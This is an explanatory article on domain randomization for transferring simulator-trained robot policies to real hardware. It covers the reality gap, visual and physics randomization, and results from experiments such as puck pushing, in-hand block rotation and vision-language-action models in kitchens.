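# Domain randomization for transferring simulator-trained policies to real robots

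## The reality gap and the idea of training on many simulators

Domain randomization is a way of training robots in simulation so that what they learn still works on the real machine. Engineers train the robot's controller in many randomly varied simulators instead of a single one made as accurate as possible. The simulators might differ in the weight of the robot's limbs, the slipperiness of the floor or the colour of the walls. Engineers hope the real robot will then look to the controller like one more variation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, traces the method from early drone navigation to robot hands, four-legged walkers and a drone that raced at champion level. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on learning by imitation, calls domain randomization the dominant remedy for the mismatch between simulators and the world.

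### Why robots practise in simulation

A policy is the rule that turns a robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, the tilt of its body) into actions, usually commands to its motors. In recent work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and reinforcement learning sets the network's weights by trial and error. Each attempt, or episode, runs until the robot finishes the task, falls over or runs out of time. At every step the robot receives a reward, a number that the designers' formula computes from what has just happened. In *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), the reward for a simulated one-legged hopper was its forward speed, plus a bonus of 1 for staying upright, minus a small penalty for effort. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the weights to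 make the actions that led to high returns more likely. A reset then returns the robot and everything around it to a starting position, and the next batch begins.

Doing this on real hardware is slow and breaks things. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) write in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that such algorithms usually need hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours to collect. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot needed 65 hours just to learn to drive without collisions, through 100 generations of controllers at 39 minutes each. Someone also has to reset the robot and charge its batteries. Sadeghi and Levine (2016) point out in *CAD2RL* that a drone learning to avoid walls has to hit a few, which a fragile quadrotor may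 not survive.

Simulation removes all of these problems. A modern simulator runs thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time, and a fall damages nothing. It can also be reset to any state without effort. Sadeghi and Levine relied heavily on such resets to try all 1,681 flight directions available to a drone from each sampled position in a simulated hallway, which would be impossible with a real drone.

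### The reality gap

The drawback of training in simulation is that a simulator never exactly matches the real robot in its surroundings. The differences between them are together called the reality gap, and they can make a policy perform worse on the real robot.

Suppose a robot must shove a box so that it stops on a mark 0.41 m away. Once the box has left the gripper, only friction slows it, and it slides a distance

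$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where v is its speed at release, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². In a simulator with friction 0.5, trial and error will arrive at a push of 2 m/s, because 4 / (2 × 0.5 × 9.81) is 0.41. If the friction of the real floor is 0.3, the same push sends the box 0.68 m, and it comes to rest 27 cm beyond the mark. The training did its job perfectly well. It produced the best push for a floor that does not exist.

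A wrong number can in principle be corrected, but sometimes the simulator lacks the mechanism altogether. The formula above assumes that friction is the same at every speed. In real contacts, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, friction varies with speed and surfaces deform under pressure, so no single value of μ reproduces every push of the box. Their survey lists many other effects that robot simulators usually leave out or idealize. Robot limbs bend and vibrate under load, gears have backlash (a little free play between the teeth), and parts wear and warm up. Battery voltage sags when the motors draw a lot of current, so the robot has less torque just when it needs it most. Many of these are unmodelled effects, meaning that the physics engine has no equation for them but the designers know about them and can imitate them roughly.

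Sensors and motors also behave differently in simulation. Simulated sensor noise often follows a bell curve of fixed width, while the errors of a real depth camera depend on distance and surface, and patches of its image go missing at the edges of objects or on shiny and transparent material. Simulated motors commonly deliver the commanded torque at once, while real motors lag, and messages between the computer and the robot can arrive late or get lost. A simulator can also start an episode with an object at an exact position and already moving at a preset speed, which nobody could set up on a real bench.

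The simulator's scoring can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that inserts a part into a fixture. The simulator may count a success when the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Better physics would not fix this error, so the designers have to rewrite the reward.

The reality gap is worse than a list of small simulator errors suggests, for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning favors any behavior that raises the return, including exploiting quirks of the simulator, so a policy can score very well in simulation with moves that don't work outside it. Second, a robot acts in a closed loop, so a slightly wrong step leaves it in a slightly unfamiliar position, from which the next step is likely to be worse.

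Many discrepancies between a simulator and reality do no harm. For example, rendering a box in the wrong colour does not affect a policy that has no camera. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return on the real robot. They argue that a perfect simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can transfer well if it is robust to the remaining differences.

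### Two remedies

System identification tries to reduce the reality gap directly. Engineers measure the real robot and set the simulator's parameters to match. For the box, one test push is enough. If the box starts sliding at 2 m/s and stops after 0.68 m, the formula gives a friction coefficient of 0.30, and the robot can train again with the correct value. A robot with dozens of joints is much harder to measure because the joints' errors mask one another, and Tobin and colleagues describe the process as time-consuming and error-prone. System identification also can't correct for backlash, wear and other effects missing from the simulator, because a measurement can only set a parameter that the simulator has.

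Domain randomization leaves the gap in place and tries to make it harmless. The designers assume that the friction lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and train on the whole interval. If the robot gets only one push and cannot tell how slippery the floor is, it has to compromise. A push of 1.73 m/s, for instance, stops the box 10 cm beyond the mark on the slippery floor and 10 cm short of it on the rough one. This reduces the worst miss from 27 cm to 10 cm, but the box stops exactly on the mark only when the friction is 0.375. The best compromise depends on how misses affect the return.

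A robot that may push twice mostly avoids this dilemma. It can see where the box stopped and nudge it the rest of the way, on any floor, without working out the friction. Training on many floors favours this kind of self-correction, since a fixed sequence of pushes fails on some of them. Much of what domain randomization achieves in practice probably comes from self-correction, and only partly from finding an action that works well on average.

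The two remedies work together. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend first shrinking the gap as far as possible, through measurement and other means, and then training the policy to cope with what is left.

### The objective

The mathematics is short. Let θ stand for the weights of the policy and ξ for a full list of simulator parameters: one friction value, one mass for every limb, one motor delay, and so on. The expected return of the policy in that one simulator is

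$$J(\theta,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, T is the length of the episode, and γ, a number no greater than 1, discounts later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning in simulation fixes ξ and looks for the θ that makes this largest. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write the randomized version as

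$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

Domain randomization changes the training objective only by adding an outer average over simulators. The designers choose a distribution p(ξ) over simulator parameters, and its spread for any one parameter is that parameter's randomization range. At the start of each episode, the computer draws a ξ from the distribution, sets up the simulator with those values and runs the policy, which in the basic method receives no information about the draw. Over many episodes, training moves the policy's weights towards values that earn a high average return across the simulators. The simulators that the distribution can produce form the simulator class, and the method relies on the real robot resembling some member of that class closely enough. Running the policy on the real robot with no further training is called zero-shot transfer.

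Designers conventionally draw the parameters once per episode. Muratore and colleagues note that this has no rigorous theoretical justification, but there are good practical reasons for it. Redrawing the parameters at every step would make the returns far noisier and would usually mean rebuilding the simulation each time. In their example, if the sizes of stacked cubes change from one instant to the next, the cubes either lose contact or cut into each other, and the stack moves unrealistically. Designers who want disturbance within an episode apply random forces to the robot instead.

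*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) repeats a common division of the parameters in ξ between visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, and dynamics randomization, which varies masses, joint friction and contact forces. Designers also vary camera position, the delay between command and movement, motor strength and sensor noise. Each of these has to be a number or setting that the simulator already offers. The main reservation about physics in *World Models* (2026) is that randomization varies parameters inside a fixed engine, so if the engine treats every body as rigid, every simulator in the class does too. Designers can add a crude stand-in for a missing effect, but they have to think of the effect first.

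### From noisy simulators to a named method

The idea predates deep learning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey addressed this warning by building a simulation from careful measurements of a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and seeking light in simulations with no noise, the measured level of noise, and twice that level. The real robot's behaviour matched the simulation very well when the noise was realistic. (Muratore and colleagues credit a 2010 paper with coining "reality gap", but the phrase is already in this title.) The Khepera was an easy case, as the experimenters acknowledged, and most robots are much harder to simulate.

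Two years later Jakobi developed the use of noise into a general principle. He argued that any simulation models only part of the world, and models even that part inaccurately. The designer fills the gaps with arbitrary choices, which a controller may come to depend on. Jakobi proposed varying all such choices at random from trial to trial, so that a controller relying on any of them would score badly and be removed from the population. He conjectured that it would not matter how inaccurate or incomplete simulations built this way were. He supported this with controllers, evolved in deliberately crude simulations, that performed a simple memory task on a Khepera robot and steered a second robot by sight towards a triangle rather than a square. These tasks were simple, so they give only limited support for such a broad conjecture.

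According to Muratore and colleagues, researchers began to vary the simulator's physical parameters directly in the 2010s. Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov did this in 2015 in *Ensemble-CIO*, using a small humanoid robot, the Darwin-OP. They had done system identification by weighing the robot's parts and testing one of its motors in isolation, but a walking plan computed from their best single model did not work on the robot, which tended to shuffle in place or get stuck. They then computed one plan that had to succeed in about ten perturbed models at once, with limb masses varied by 20% and the contact points on the body shifted by a few millimetres. With feedback from the joints, the robot walked forward without falling in 90% of 20 trials, sideways in 95%, and turned in 80%. The team did not measure how reliably it got up from the floor because its control board failed. The new gait was visibly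 more cautious, with more and smaller steps, and the foot was lifted higher and set down flat. The movements were precomputed, so the experiment shows the value of an ensemble of models rather than of reinforcement learning.

Rajeswaran and colleagues brought the idea to neural-network policies in 2016, though only in simulation. Their hopper, trained with a single torso mass, fell over when tested with a slightly different one. In a broader comparison, they varied mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia. A policy trained for average performance over the whole distribution had a mean return of 3,224 across the test simulators, compared with 1,710 for a policy trained only on the central values. Because the test simulators came from the same family as the training ones, the result is evidence of robustness to wrong parameter values but not much evidence of robustness to missing physics.

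The same year, Sadeghi and Levine flew a real drone with a policy learned entirely in simulation. They trained it in synthetic hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture, reasoning that wider variation was more likely to include the properties of real scenes. In one building at Berkeley, the drone covered 164 m with 6 collisions, against 13 for a simpler controller over about the same distance. That controller had also learned only from simulated images, so the difference reflects their learning algorithm more than randomization. The evidence for transfer is that the drone could fly down real corridors at all. It also flew into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind the drone, and the simulated hallways had contained no glass doors.

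Tobin and colleagues popularized the term "domain randomization" in 2017, when they trained a network on randomized images to locate objects on a table. They hypothesized that if the simulated scenes vary widely enough, a network trained on them may treat real scenes as "just another variation". They wrote that the method could in principle apply to any component of the reality gap, and they chose to test it on camera images.

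## Randomizing what the camera sees

### Finding an object on a table

In that test, Tobin and colleagues used a network only to estimate the position of a particular object on a table, such as a cone or a cube, from one colour webcam image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Ordinary motion-planning software then worked out how the arm should move, so the network was one component of a controller, not a full policy. It could learn entirely from rendered images, which were labelled exactly and automatically because the simulator already stores the object's coordinates.

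For each training image, the computer built a new scene. It put the object somewhere on the table and added between 0 and 10 distractors, which are other objects that the network has to ignore. It chose a separate texture for every surface, including the table, floor, background and robot. Each texture was one random colour, a gradient between two random colours or a checker pattern in two random colours. It also varied the number of lights, their positions and directions, and the sharpness of their highlights. It moved the camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around a rough guess at the real position, turned it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6°), changed the field of view by up to 5% and added random noise to the pixels. Nobody tried to make the scenes look real, and the renderer was the basic one that comes with the physics engine.

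Sadeghi and Levine had also varied textures for their drone, but they drew them from a library of about 200 mostly realistic materials. Tobin's team used random patterns, which gave them hundreds of thousands of distinct scenes. Their task also required more precision, because a drone in a corridor needs only a rough idea of where the walls are, while a gripper that is 4 cm off will probably miss the object.

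The team trained a separate network for each of eight geometric solids and tested them on 480 photographs, 60 per solid, taken from 70 to 105 cm away. A third of the photographs showed the solid alone, a third added distractors, and in the rest another object also hid part of the solid. The team did not control the lighting or clear the tape and wires from the floor. The average error was within 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Averaging their results over the eight solids gives 1.0 cm for a solid alone, 1.2 cm with distractors and 1.6 cm when something hid part of it. The worst case was a partly hidden tetrahedron, at 3.2 cm with a spread of 5.8 cm, so a few of those estimates must have been far off. The team tried six combinations of training settings for each network and reported the best, so the reported errors may be slightly too low.

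Randomization therefore left a gap of roughly a centimetre, which was small enough for picking things up. Using two of the most accurate networks, a Fetch robot (a wheeled base with one arm) grasped the right object in 38 of 40 attempts in increasingly cluttered scenes. Some distractors lay in orientations that had never occurred in training, and some had the same colour as the target. The robot also picked up a can of Spam in 9 of 10 attempts from among other groceries that had not appeared in the simulated scenes.

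### Which variations mattered

Tobin's team then removed parts of the training setup one at a time. Distractors mattered most, and training without them raised the error on photographs with distractors from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Training with a stationary simulated camera raised the errors by 0.5 to 0.7 cm. Leaving out the pixel noise barely changed accuracy, although the team found that a little noise made training more stable.

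With 10,000 training images, errors grew considerably when there were fewer than 1,000 different textures. With 1,000 textures, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000. For small training sets, then, varying the textures was more useful than varying the arrangement of objects.

With enough simulated images, a network that started from random weights did nearly as well as one pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team had expected pretraining to be necessary. The pretrained network did better when images were scarce, and was fairly accurate with only 5,000 of them. This experiment is stronger evidence for randomization than the drone flights were, because the network trained from scratch learned from coloured checkerboards and no real photographs. The drone's network had started from ImageNet weights, so some of its success in real corridors could have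 come from real photographs.

### Why unrealistic images work

It may seem odd that training on ugly, impossible images prepares a network for real ones. A small calculation helps. Suppose a network has two cues to how far along the table a cube stands. The cube's outline gives the position y with an error e, typically 0.5 cm. The second cue is shading. The table gets darker with distance from the lamp, so brightness also gives the position, and in a simulator with one fixed lamp it does so perfectly. If the lamp moves by a distance L, the position read from the brightness shifts by L too. A network that puts a weight b on shading and 1 − b on the outline estimates

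$$\hat{y} = (1-b)(y+e) + b(y+L) = y + (1-b)\,e + b\,L.$$

Training looks for the weight with the smallest average squared error. If e and L are independent and average zero, that weight is

$$b = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2+\sigma_L^2},$$

where σ_e and σ_L are the standard deviations of e and L over the training images.

With a fixed lamp, σ_L is 0 and b is 1, so the network uses shading alone and makes no errors in simulation. In a real room where the lamp stands 10 cm from its simulated place, every estimate is off by 10 cm. If the simulated lamp instead moves at random with a standard deviation of 5 cm, b falls to 0.01, and the same room adds an error of only 0.1 cm. The simulated lamp is rarely 10 cm out of place during training, but this hardly matters because the network has mostly stopped using shading. A standard deviation of 0.5 cm is too small, leaving b at 0.5 and the error at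 5 cm. Real networks are not linear, so a lamp far outside the training range could still cause large errors, but the same principle applies. When a feature varies independently of the right answer, it stops being useful for predicting that answer, and training shifts the network's weight to features that remain reliable.

The calculation also implies that randomization should make a network less accurate in simulation, since the network gives up a perfect cue for one with an error of 0.5 cm. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI found this for orientation in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They trained a network, with and without randomized rendering, to read the state of the cube from three cameras while the hand manipulated it. On simulated images, the orientation error was 3.95° without randomization and 6.52° with it. On real images, it was 128.83° without randomization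 and 7.81° with it. Two random orientations differ by about 126° on average, so the network trained without randomization did no better than guessing. That network's error in locating the cube rose from 3 mm in simulation to 69 mm on real images, while the randomized network's rose from 2.6 mm to 6.5 mm.

Widening the variation had the same two effects on a smaller scale. When Akkaya and colleagues used an automatic procedure to widen the ranges of lighting, surface gloss and pixel noise during training, the orientation error rose to 15.8° on simulated images, because they had become harder, and fell slightly to 7.5° on real ones. A low error in simulation is therefore a poor reason to prefer one vision network over another. The remaining errors still hurt performance. Over ten trials with each method, the hand averaged 26.8 successful moves when sensors inside the cube reported the angles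 of its faces, and 12.8 when the network estimated them from the cameras.

Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, use causal inference to explain why randomization works. They treat changing the colour of the simulated table as an intervention, like an experimenter's change to one variable in a trial. Features that cause reward keep their relation to it through every such change, while accidental correlations break. They derive two practical rules: variations need not be realistic, as long as they vary the things that differ between simulation and reality, and a variation is safe if it leaves the rewards and the effects of actions unchanged. In their example, a robot has to reach a red target. The designers can recolour the table and background freely, but if they also recolour the target, the image no longer shows what the robot is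 rewarded for reaching. In their own training scenes, the arm and the target kept their appearance, so the network could use both.

The supporting theorem assumes that reward depends linearly on the underlying variables, with Gaussian noise, and that training includes an intervention on every one of them. A robot learning from camera images meets neither condition, so the theorem is better treated as design guidance than as a guarantee. Mozifian and colleagues also warn that varying a relevant factor too much can hurt transfer. They got better transfer, including to a real seven-jointed arm, when they added a term to the training objective that pushed the network to represent equivalent situations similarly, regardless of colour.

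But a network can rely on anything the designers hold constant in simulation, whether or not it is constant in reality. Tobin's team fixed the height of the table, which let their network estimate an object's position from a single 2D image. If the real table had been lower than the simulated one, nothing in training would have taught the network to detect the difference.

### Colours or geometry

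This turned out to matter a great deal for the large networks now used in much of robot manipulation. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one such model on simulated demonstrations of five two-armed tasks, including pressing a bell, stacking two bowls and hitting a block with a hammer. They used 100 demonstrations for each task and each kind of randomization, and ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots. These trials varied the table covering, lighting, objects, clutter and object positions.

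They randomized five factors separately and then together, drawing new values once per episode. The last column gives the real-robot success rate averaged over the five tasks.

| What varied in training | Range | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 7% |
| Distractors | 731 objects | 8% |
| Lighting | colour, type, intensity, position | 13% |
| Background | 11,000 surface textures | 15% |
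| Camera position | up to 1 cm | 21% |
| Table height | up to 3 cm either way | 27% |
| All five | as above | 38% |

Moving the table by up to 3 cm helped more than training with 11,000 textures did. Jin and colleagues think spatial variation strengthens the link between what is in the image and how the arm moves. This is plausible, because if a camera looks down at 45° and the table is 3 cm lower than in training, the network will misplace everything on it by 3 cm horizontally, enough to miss the handle of a cup. A real table and camera never match the simulator exactly, so a network that relies on one exact arrangement will always be slightly wrong. A policy trained at many heights has to use other evidence, perhaps the position of the gripper relative to the object.

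Colours probably mattered less here than in 2017 because the model's image encoders had already learned from large collections of ordinary photographs, but they still mattered. Randomizing table height alone gave an average of about 27%, and randomizing backgrounds and camera positions as well raised it to 34%.

The result for distractors is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. They were essential in Tobin's experiment, but here they added only about one percentage point on their own, even though clutter on the real table hurt performance more than any other change. In the hammer task, the robot failed all 600 trials with clutter on the table, even with the policy trained with every factor randomized. The 100 demonstrations may be too few for a policy to learn what to ignore. Tobin's networks had 20,000 images in that comparison, each with a new set of distractors.

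The number of distinct scenes may also explain a second finding. Colours and camera positions do not affect the physics, so the simulator can change them every frame instead of once per episode. When Jin and colleagues did this, the average success rate on the real robot rose by about 6 percentage points each for camera position and background. The gain for lighting was under 1 point, which could easily be chance. They attribute the improvement to the policy no longer fitting itself to a static scene. But a hundred demonstrations with one background each contain only a hundred backgrounds, far fewer than the 1,000 textures that Tobin's networks needed, while changing the background every frame yields thousands. If variety is the real cause, a designer who can simulate many thousands of episodes has less to gain from changing the background within each one.

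Jin and colleagues also tested whether realistic images matter more than the early work implied. Ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light, improved success on the real robot, but rendering at still higher quality added little. Realistic images are therefore not necessary for transfer but can still help.

Policies can also become more robust without randomization. In a variant of the same model, reinforcement learning in an unrandomized simulator raised average success on the real robot from 5.6% to 33.4%, nearly as much as randomizing all five factors had achieved for imitation learning. Randomizing the scenes during reinforcement learning raised it further, to 42.8%. Reinforcement learning may have helped because a policy that learns by trial and error practises recovering from its own mistakes, while one that only copies successful demonstrations does not.

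### Randomizing whole kitchens

Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, applied the approach on a much larger scale, to a two-armed robot on wheels that has to find objects in a kitchen as well as handle them. Their model learned only from simulation, mostly from about 200,000 trajectories in 100 generated houses. The ranges cover both sides of the distinction that Jin's team drew:

- Camera position varied with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and its angle by up to 5° either way.
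- Cabinet height varied around 85 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the robot could start anywhere in the room that was free of obstacles.
- Light intensity ranged from about a third of the standard value to nearly three times it, and colour temperature from a warm 2,700 K to a bluish 9,000 K.
- There were 33 wall materials, 18 floor materials, 80 mugs, 40 bowls and 20 bottles, and objects could be any colour.

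The robot itself stayed nearly black, with colour values between 0 and 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. This makes sense because the designers know the real robot's colour, and its arms are a useful landmark.

The baseline was π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model that Baik and Lee fine-tuned on 200 real demonstrations per task, all collected in one mock kitchen. The table gives the number of trials in which each robot completed the whole task.

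| Where the robot worked | SimVLA | π0.5 with real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen used for the demonstrations | 38 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Same kitchen, objects and furniture moved | 41 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Same kitchen, new backgrounds and lighting | 35 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| A pantry | 26 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| A real home | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Training on real demonstrations worked better than simulated training in the room where people had recorded them, but was almost useless in a different room. Simulated training had a mediocre success rate that held up everywhere. Moving the furniture hurt π0.5 more than changing the lighting, which fits the finding that geometry is the harder part. Baik and Lee suggest that π0.5 coped better with new lighting because its fine-tuning included image augmentation, which alters pictures after the camera has taken them. This form of visual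 randomization can easily vary colours, but it can't produce a view of a drawer from an angle that nobody recorded.

SimVLA also led under new backgrounds and lighting on Baik and Lee's preferred measure, the share of subgoals reached, by 54% to 47%. It is unclear how much of its advantage comes from randomization. Baik and Lee did not test the randomized factors one by one, and their model also had far more data than its rival, plus a million simulated questions and answers about where objects were and what the robot should do next.

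## Randomizing physics, delays and sensor noise

Randomizing the colour of a table teaches a policy to ignore it, but the policy cannot ignore the table's friction, because the right push depends on it. When designers randomize the physics, the policy has to either find actions that work acceptably across the whole range or infer the current conditions and adjust. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) compared both kinds of policy on a real robot arm.

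### Pushing a puck

The arm, a seven-jointed Fetch, had to push a puck to a random target on a table. The puck had a radius of 6.5 cm, and an attempt succeeded if the puck finished within 7 cm of the target. A motion-capture system, which follows markers with several cameras, tracked the puck. The policy received the position and motion of both the puck and the arm, and it set a new target angle for every joint about 25 times a second.

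The reward was −1 at each step while the puck was off the target and 0 while it was on it, so an arm that never got the puck to the target had nothing to learn from. Peng's team therefore used a training algorithm that replayed failed episodes as though the puck's final position had been the target.

The team simulated the task in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, and randomized 95 parameters. The main ranges were:

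| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each part of the arm | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Strength of the joint controller | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real one weighed about 0.2 kg) |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Height of the table | 73 to 77 cm |

The computer drew masses, damping, friction and controller strength evenly on a logarithmic scale, which matters for ranges this wide. Drawing friction evenly between 0.1 and 5 would have put only 18% of episodes below 1, where most everyday materials lie, compared with 59% on the logarithmic scale.

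These values stayed fixed during each episode, but the timing and the sensor noise changed at every step. Each command lasted 40 ms plus a random extra time, which averaged between 1 and 8 ms depending on the episode. This was a simple model of a controller that responds late. The team did little to calibrate the simulator, and the joints of the real and simulated arms moved quite differently in response to the same commands.

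Their main policy was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a common type of recurrent network. A recurrent network has memory because it carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation. They compared this policy with a memoryless network and with a network that received the last eight observations and actions as extra input.

| Policy | Success in randomized simulators | Success on the real arm |
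|---|---|---|
| Memory, randomized training | 91% | 25 of 28 |
| Last eight steps as input, randomized training | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| No memory, randomized training | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| No memory, no randomization | 51% | 0 of 10 |

The policy trained without randomization succeeded in half of the randomized simulators but never on the real arm, so randomization clearly helped. The evidence that memory helped is weaker, since the gap between success rates of 89% and 70% over so few trials could be partly due to chance.

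The team then trained more policies with memory, holding one factor constant in each. The success rate on the real robot fell to 5 of 17 trials without variation in timing and to 3 of 12 without sensor noise. It was 13 of 27 with the puck's friction fixed and 14 of 22 with the arm's masses fixed. A few milliseconds of random delay therefore seem to have mattered more than a sixteenfold range of masses. Delay matters because a robot that reacts to old information keeps correcting errors it has already corrected, and so overshoots.

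Finally, they attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which reduced the friction and made the contact irregular. The policy succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as before. No simulated puck had a packet under it, so this is some evidence of robustness beyond the randomized parameters, although pushing a puck to within 7 cm of its target leaves plenty of room for correction. The policy had also learned to bring the puck back when it overshot, and sometimes the arm pressed on one edge to tip the puck up before sliding it into place.

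### Turning a block in a robot hand

In a later and much harder test, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a humanlike five-fingered hand with tendons pulled by electric motors. The block lay on the palm, and the hand had to turn it to within 0.4 radians (23°) of a target orientation, after which a new target appeared. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations. The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle to the target, plus 5 for reaching it and minus 20 for a drop. The policy chose an action every 80 ms.

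The real hand had tendons and soft fingertips, while the simulated hand had rigid fingertips and motors that turned the joints directly. Before randomizing anything, the team moved each real finger back and forth for a few minutes in total and adjusted 264 values in the simulator until the simulated fingers moved similarly. These values became the centres of the randomization ranges. The team found that the centres had to be physically reasonable, even with substantial randomization around them.

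| Parameter | Random change, drawn once per episode |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | multiplied by 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Masses of the block and hand parts | multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Damping of the joints | multiplied by 0.3 to 3 |
| Strength of the motors' response | multiplied by 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Limits of joint movement | shifted, with a standard deviation of 0.15 radians (9°) |
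| Gravity, in each of three directions | shifted, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s² |

Varying gravity in simulation covers small errors in how the real hand is mounted, because a sideways pull of 0.4 m/s² is equivalent to tilting the hand by about 2°.

Most of these ranges are much narrower than Peng's. Andrychowicz's team had calibrated their simulator more carefully, and turning a block in the fingers also leaves less room for compromise than pushing a puck. Researchers still randomize the same parameters. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) randomizes mass, friction, motor response and outside forces, with friction between half and twice the standard value.

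### Errors that persist and errors that change

The team added two kinds of noise to the policy's observations. Some errors they drew once per episode and kept, and others they drew afresh at every step. To see why both are necessary, suppose that the block is still and that each reading of its position contains a constant error with standard deviation σ_c and a changing error with standard deviation σ_u. A policy with memory can average n readings, and the remaining error is then

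$$\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n}}.$$

For the fingertips, the constant error was 1 mm and the changing error 2 mm, so a single reading is off by 2.2 mm and the average of two seconds of readings (25 of them) by 1.1 mm. For the block, the constant error was 5 mm and the changing error 1 mm, so averaging only reduces the error from 5.1 mm to 5.0 mm. If the team had used only noise that changes at every step, the policy could have learned to trust averages that are much less accurate in reality, where a badly placed marker or a misaligned camera causes the same error all day.

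The motor commands had similar noise, mostly of the changing kind, with a standard deviation of 5% of the full range of movement.

Recent papers differ in how often they resample noise and delay. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) redraws sensor and command noise at every step, including a delay of up to three steps. *Ego2Real* (2026), which concerns two-handed manipulation, draws a command delay and an offset for each hand's joints once per episode, to represent errors that remain after calibration. The better choice presumably depends on whether the error is constant, like a joint's wrong zero point, or varies over time, like delay from network congestion.

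Jin and colleagues found that changing backgrounds and camera positions at every frame helped, but their result concerns images and probably does not carry over, because a policy benefits from estimating a constant error in a joint but gains nothing from working out the colour of the wall.

### Imitating what the engine lacks

Andrychowicz's team also added crude imitations of several unmodelled effects.

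The most elaborate imitation was for backlash. When a motor in the real hand reverses, it has to take up slack in the tendon before the finger moves. The team therefore gave each simulated joint a slack variable s, which runs from −1 (taut in one direction) to 1 (taut in the other). A command a changes it to

$$s' = \mathrm{clip}\big(s + a\,\delta\,\Delta t,\; -1,\; 1\big),$$

where Δt is the time step, δ is a constant for that joint and direction, and "clip" means that s stops at −1 or 1. The command has essentially no effect until s reaches the end that the command points to, and full effect after that. If aδΔt is 0.25, for example, a joint that reverses from −1 to 1 stands still for eight steps. The team estimated δ from the real hand and drew a slightly different value for each episode.

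They imitated delay by giving each motor a 50% chance, at the start of each episode, of receiving all its commands one step (80 ms) late. On the real robot, the network took about 25 ms to compute an action, and communication between the computers added more delay. The length of each step also varied a little, as it had for Peng's arm.

The motion-capture system sometimes lost track of a marker, so in simulation, fingertip markers froze for a second at a time, with a probability of 0.2 per second. A marker also froze whenever another finger or the block came too close to it, because the cameras would then be unable to see it on the real hand. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) imitates similar failures in camera tracking by repeating the object's last position instead of the current one in 3% of steps, and by delaying the position by up to 150 ms.

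To account for other effects missing from the simulator, the team pushed the block at random. In a typical episode, the chance of a new push was about 1% per step, or roughly one push every eight seconds. Each push had a force on the order of a tenth of the block's weight and faded slowly. The pushes do not represent any particular effect, but they keep the policy from relying on the block staying exactly where the physics engine predicts.

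*Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026), a paper on remotely controlled robot hands, uses a simpler method than the earlier backlash model. It randomly withholds new commands from some simulated joints, so that they keep following old ones. This imitates real joints, which differ in backlash and response speed, whereas simulated joints otherwise move in perfect synchrony. Of the measures the paper tested for transferring a policy to real hands, this one had the largest effect.

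### Sensors that the policy did without

Simulating a sensor's errors requires some idea of how the real errors behave. Where the team had none, they did not give the sensor's readings to the policy. The Shadow hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, each of which measures the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon. The pressure rises with the force on the fingertip, but it also depends on the air pressure, the temperature and the shape of the contact. A simulator can easily report whether a finger is touching the block, but the team thought the real sensor's readings would be hard to simulate. They also withheld readings from the joint-angle sensors, which were noisy and hard to calibrate, and used them only in the low-level controllers that drive the motors.

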